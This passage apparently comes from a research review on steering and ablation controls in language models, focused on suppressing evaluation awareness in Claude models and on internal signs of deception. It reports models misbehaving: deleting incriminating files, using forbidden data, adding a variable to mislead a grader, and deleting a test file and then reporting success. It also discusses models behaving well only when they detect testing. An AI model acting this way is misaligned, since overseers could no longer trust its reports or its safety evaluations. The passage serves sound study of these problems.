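When the sizes match, a random direction may do too much damage instead of too little. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of ways to keep models from revealing personal information, notes that an arbitrary direction may push the model off-distribution and disrupt it for reasons unrelated to personal information. As a fairer control, the study replaced each selected feature's direction with the directions of 20 random features from the same sparse autoencoder and kept the size of the change the same at every token.

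The number of random directions matters too. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested a defense against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. The chosen direction reduced the attack's success rate to 2.6%, compared with 19.1% for a matched random control. The p-value was still 0.125, because the researchers had drawn only a few random directions. A chosen direction that is no better than n random ones still has a 1 in n + 1 chance of ranking first. A researcher needs at least 19 random directions to reduce that chance to 5%.

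The same study used random directions to examine side effects. Two random directions impaired ordinary tasks more than the chosen direction did, so much of the harm to those tasks probably came from disturbing the model in any direction.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Language models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and their internal activity can indicate this even when their text doesn't. Researchers call both evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. It matters because a model might behave well only when a situation resembles a test, and safety tests would then make it look better than it is.

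Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on a model released in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this influence. The researchers used 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Normally, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

The researchers then suppressed directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI undergoing a test and one about an AI having a conversation. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehavior, usually to 1–5% and at most to 8–9%.

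Ten random features of the same size reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehavior, which suggests that a strong disturbance alone does not make the model misbehave. But the researchers matched the random features in size only to the other features. The four contrast directions had no standard size, so the control is less informative about them. The top result was also the highest of many rates, so it may be partly luck.

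Unlike ablation, which sets a state's component along a direction to a particular value, suppression here subtracted a fixed amount at every token. If a state extends 2 units along the direction and the researchers subtract 5, it ends up at −3, past zero, where the signal is absent. Anthropic chose the strength by trial and error, looking for large effects without obvious breakdown, and excluded garbled transcripts. The reported rates therefore describe only cases in which the model remained coherent, as in the invented example about refusal.

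A model can write coherent text even when its judgment is impaired. In one transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual when the model misbehaves without intervention. Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. In another transcript, the model used data marked as forbidden and wrote that doing so violated the rules. A failure to understand the rules can't explain that case, but the intervention might still have weakened whatever normally makes the model follow them.

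A direction might also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behavior. Suppressing that direction would then cause misbehavior even if awareness had no influence on behavior. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting sentences did not mention good or bad conduct, but does not rule it out.

Suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehavior from zero cases to one or a few in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehavior stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the suppression, so evaluation awareness can't fully explain why the final version behaves better.

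Anthropic also looked at natural variation between responses, which avoids unnatural internal states. It ran the earlier version ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence that the features are instructive, because a permissive part would be less likely to track differences between responses. The suppression experiments alone can't distinguish the two roles. Anthropic points out that awareness of a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, which wouldn't require strategic deception.

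### Later models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, suppressing one contrast direction moderately increased misbehavior, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. In tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero under every condition.

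Suppressing these directions did not significantly change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions. Anthropic ran this test to check whether the model was hiding its abilities, but the result is also some evidence against general damage. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's judgment remained intact.

The near-zero result for blackmail is hard to interpret because the suppression was incomplete. The researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, to look for awareness that did not appear in the text. Suppression reduced this hidden awareness, but the oracle still detected it fairly often. As with partial silencing of auditory cortex, the remaining awareness might have been enough to keep behavior unchanged.

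The estimated rate of hidden awareness may also be too high. The researchers examined 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if the oracle's description of even one token suggested awareness. If the oracle gave false alarms independently on 1% of tokens, it would flag about 40% of transcripts with no awareness (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

For Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, Anthropic used better random controls, built in the same way as the test-related directions but from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. It also capped the intervention at roughly the greatest strength that kept broken output negligible. Suppressing any of the three test-related directions moderately increased misbehavior, again mostly cooperation with misuse. The model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any suppression.

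These results make a purely generic disturbance a less plausible explanation, but the three directions may each combine several things. One came from contrasting descriptions of AIs that behave differently when observed with descriptions of AIs that don't. Those descriptions concern conduct as well as awareness, so suppressing the direction could change conduct directly. The evidence supports a causal role for these directions in cautious behavior but doesn't show whether that role is instructive or permissive.

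None of the three reports compares subtracting a direction with setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on a matched prompt. They also don't show what would happen if researchers set a model's test awareness in ordinary use to its level during a test. If the model then became more cautious, that would be better evidence that the direction carries information the model uses.

Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided some of this uncertainty by creating a model whose behavior they knew depended on whether it was being tested. They trained it to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data in a computer program, more often during tests than in ordinary use. Adding a vector to its internal state made it behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. They had built the vector from the model as it was before this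 training, so they couldn't have fitted it to the new behavior.

This shows that suppressing evaluation awareness can reveal how a model behaves outside tests, at least when researchers have made awareness instructive by training the model's behavior to depend on it. In a model that developed such a dependence by itself, the signal might be spread over more directions. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that changing test awareness can affect how readily models comply with harmful requests.

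The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words.

### Deception and broad misalignment

There is much less evidence about deception itself. Opus 4.6 scored near zero on a test of willingness to help users deceive others, whether or not the researchers suppressed evaluation awareness. In Mythos Preview, deception toward users increased slightly, but only through small changes in the graders' ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. These experiments tested whether evaluation awareness restrains deception and did not locate a component that produces deception.

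Anthropic found internal activity that seemed to accompany deception. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small automated programs). It used them anyway and added an unused variable to indicate that it hadn't. The output of a tool that translates internal activity into text described the variable as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the task, although the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

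In another case, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active at that moment. Anthropic did not test whether either action would have changed without the hidden activity about graders. An ablation would be hard to interpret with only a few such episodes, because the model might not repeat the behavior even without the ablation.

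Two features linked to misalignment became less active during training in the scenarios that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave. One responds to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, the other to attempts to manipulate a model by describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic considers this a sign that the model's alignment really improved. But the company reports only the change in activity, which can't show that these features cause misbehavior. They may just respond to text in which misbehavior occurs.

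Training on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. Nadaf's software library checks for a related pattern in reward models, testing whether their preferences change together across six areas, including deception, sabotage and self-preservation. Nadaf interprets a high correlation as evidence of a single underlying mechanism. But separate mechanisms could also produce correlated scores if they respond to the same wording or were shaped by the same training examples. To show a shared mechanism, a researcher would have to ablate a candidate component and find that several kinds of misbehavior decreased together while the model remained coherent and capable.
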